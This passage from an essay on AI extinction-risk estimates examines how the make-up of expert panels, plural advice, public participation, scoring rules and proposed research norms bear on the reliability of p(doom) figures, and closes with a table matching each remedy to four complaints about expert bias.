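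A combined estimate also depends on who chooses the panel. Suppose a panel has 15 AI specialists and five superforecasters, and each member gives their group's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from the 2022 tournament. The average would be 2.3%. With those numbers reversed, it would be 1.0%. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which asked experts about two flame retardants, says its mix of experts almost certainly affected the outcome.

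Mixed panels can't correct a mistake that all their members share, but they can bring up dangers that one field would miss, as long as the organisers let them. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots* describes a Belgian project that chose polluted areas to study with the help of environmental scientists, policy experts and social scientists. The natural scientists on the organising team insisted on judging the public health and research questions themselves, partly because they thought they already had enough expertise. This is a clear example of what Abbott describes as a profession defending its jurisdiction.

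Another approach has experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the real ones, then gives more weight to those whose stated uncertainty better matches the answers to the test questions. Resources' *Science Forecasting Special Sauce* mentions a study of foodborne illness that used 14 test questions. The method avoids choosing experts by their opinions, but it works only if the test questions resemble the real ones. Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had almost no relationship to people's estimates for 2100, so it's hard to know what a good test question about extinction would be.

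### Reporting the disagreement

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy and has served on advisory committees, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that experts should resist pressure to give governments a single answer. He wants advice to be "plural and conditional", with experts describing several reasonable interpretations and saying which assumptions, values and interests each depends on.

His main evidence is a collection of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would not have known how much its results depended on its assumptions.

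Stirling says the Bank of England already does something similar when it sets interest rates, by publishing its committee members' differing recommendations and their reasons. The example shows that people can disagree openly and still make a decision. However, the committee votes, and its members soon see what happens to inflation, while advisers on AI catastrophe would get no such feedback.

Stirling also tried the approach on genetically modified crops, in a 1999 study that Unilever funded. He and his colleagues mapped how advisers' rankings of the options depended on how they framed the problem. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, liked them. In 2003 a British review of the crops openly reported gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. Stirling, who was on the panel, thinks this helped supporters and opponents work together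 because neither side had to win. By 2010 nobody had repeated the experiment.

One adviser might say that an AI catastrophe is fairly likely if companies race to automate research and the resulting systems hide their goals. Another might say it's very unlikely if organisations adopt AI slowly and keep people in charge. A government could then ask which conditions hold, and perhaps try to change them.

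Sarewitz objects that politicians already have too many competing truths to choose from. Stirling replies that a single answer is easier to manipulate, because nobody sees the choices behind it. Both problems are real, but a politician who has to pick between published alternatives at least has to do it in the open. Somebody must still decide which interpretations are reasonable enough to include, and that person's background could influence the decision.

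### Asking the public

Some members of the existential-risk community make a similar charge. Cremer and Kemp write that a view of risk so dependent on speculation will inevitably express researchers' "personal preferences, biases, and imagination". They want to bring people with different values and professions into the field, and to have citizens' assemblies consider its policy proposals before governments adopt them.

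Part of their argument is about fairness, since everyone would bear the risk. They object, for example, that Ord recommends research into aligned AI instead of stopping or delaying AI development. People who hope that technology will transform humanity may be more willing than others to accept the danger of building such a system, and more expertise in computer science can't settle that disagreement.

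They also claim that wider participation would make predictions more accurate. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically and in simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. But in Hong and Page's model, everybody recognises a better solution once someone finds it. If a citizens' assembly changed its p(doom) from 5% to 2%, nobody could tell whether the new estimate was better.

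Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic are a more direct test. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* reports that experts gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside them. Members of the public, including those who were good with numbers, were even more overconfident. They were also less accurate, as in the 2022 tournament. Most of the experts predicted substantially fewer infections and deaths than occurred, so they underestimated a danger in their own field.

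The UCL team that surveyed AI researchers has called for more dialogue about AI too. Dialogue can reveal neglected harms and show which risks people are willing to accept, but it doesn't make anyone's probability estimates more accurate. Cremer and Kemp partly allow for this when they suggest separating the study of what could cause extinction from the ethics of which futures are worth having. The public could then have the final say on the ethical questions without having to estimate the risks.

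The public might not side with critics of the extinction story. Cremer and Kemp point out that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and in the UCL survey the public was about three times as likely as AI researchers to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. An assembly could hear the case that AI is a "normal technology" and still vote for a pause.

### Doing without the numbers

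Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would rather governments ignored these estimates. They don't object to forecasting as research. But a government that restricts what people do owes them a justification, and they see only three ways to justify a probability:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who make up a reference class. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these tells us whether we could lose control of a superintelligence.
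- **A model.** Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to large ones and use physics to estimate the damage. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction.
- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a model, forecasters have to guess. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

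We might trust someone's guess if they had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts, can't help much here. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so exaggerates every danger less likely than that. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

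These numbers are so large because the two people forecast different events, most of them not rare. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. That is still a lot, but researchers could use them to detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They still couldn't tell whether someone who was accurate about floods and coups was also accurate about AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

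Narayanan and Kapoor also note that one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. They mention reasons for underestimation as well, but set them aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That principle is about government and can't show that the estimates are too high.

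Replacing numbers with words would not remove the confusion either. Morgan describes an American scientific advisory committee whose members gave minimum probabilities for "likely" that ranged over four orders of magnitude. Numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

Some risk analysts think refusing to quantify a risk is an evasion. They have estimated the risks of reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions for decades without enough data. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* calls "deep uncertainty", where experts can't agree on causes or probabilities, a "fig leaf" for going back to unstructured guessing. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance is more careful. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance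 on Uncertainty Analysis*, experts can quantify their uncertainty about any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that extinction from AI doesn't meet that condition.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare or unique. Another common reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities, because their decisions imply them. Suppose an American safety rule would cost $34 billion and cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.01%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a probability.

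This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that leaving out the number makes a decision neutral. But the decision implies only that the risk is above or below a threshold, and the threshold itself depends on a guess about how well the rule would work. The government might also reject the rule for other reasons, such as its effect on free speech. And with stakes this large, the same arithmetic can justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

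The calculation does show when the exact estimate doesn't matter. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both well above 0.01%, so both groups would favour this imaginary rule. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also work if the risk is high.

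### Rules for alignment research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026), of Lancaster University, proposes eight principles to change how researchers support their claims. Researchers would publish their plans and data, report failures, disclose funding and any special access to models, and keep a register of what they don't know. An independent team would try to disprove important claims. Speculative work would need little more than clear labels, while claims used to justify releasing a system or making policy would have to meet all eight principles.

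In a pilot, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Ten papers and one judge aren't much evidence, and a larger study is under way. Navaie also checked eight influential papers and says that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published averages for three of the four groups are between 0.75 and 1 out of 2.

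Navaie hopes the rules would let outsiders challenge a close-knit community's claims. But he designed them mainly to catch false reassurance, while the critics are worried about false alarms. He tells researchers to treat every claim that a system is safe as though it were false. A p(doom) used to support a law would have to meet the strictest standard, but no independent team could replicate it. The rules would be more useful for the experiments that people cite when they explain their p(doom).

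### Which remedy answers which complaint?

The charge contains four separate complaints, and no remedy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | Experts choose dangers from their own field | They describe them in its terms | They overstate the probability | They gain from being believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | No, the organisers choose the danger | Partly, opponents must understand each other | Shows where estimates differ, not who is right | No |
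| Expert elicitation with a mixed panel | Yes, if the panel can add dangers | Yes | Only if the test questions are similar enough | Partly, if rival interests take part |
| Plural advice | Yes | Yes | Shows what the estimate depends on | Partly, by naming interests |
| Public participation | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, by moving decisions away from experts |
| No probabilities in policy | No | No | Removes the number but not the belief | No |
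| Navaie's rules | No | Partly, through outside review | Partly, for claims that others can test | Yes, through disclosure |

The remedies work best for choosing and describing dangers, because someone from another field can immediately point out what is missing. They work least well for estimating probabilities, because correcting an estimate would require evidence that nobody has yet. Disclosing experts' interests helps readers see that an expert had a reason to exaggerate, but they still can't tell from this whether she did.

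Researchers could measure how much any of these methods depends on who takes part. They could run the same procedure on the same AI risk with two panels, chosen by people who disagree about that risk, and compare the results. Nobody seems to have done this for extinction risk.
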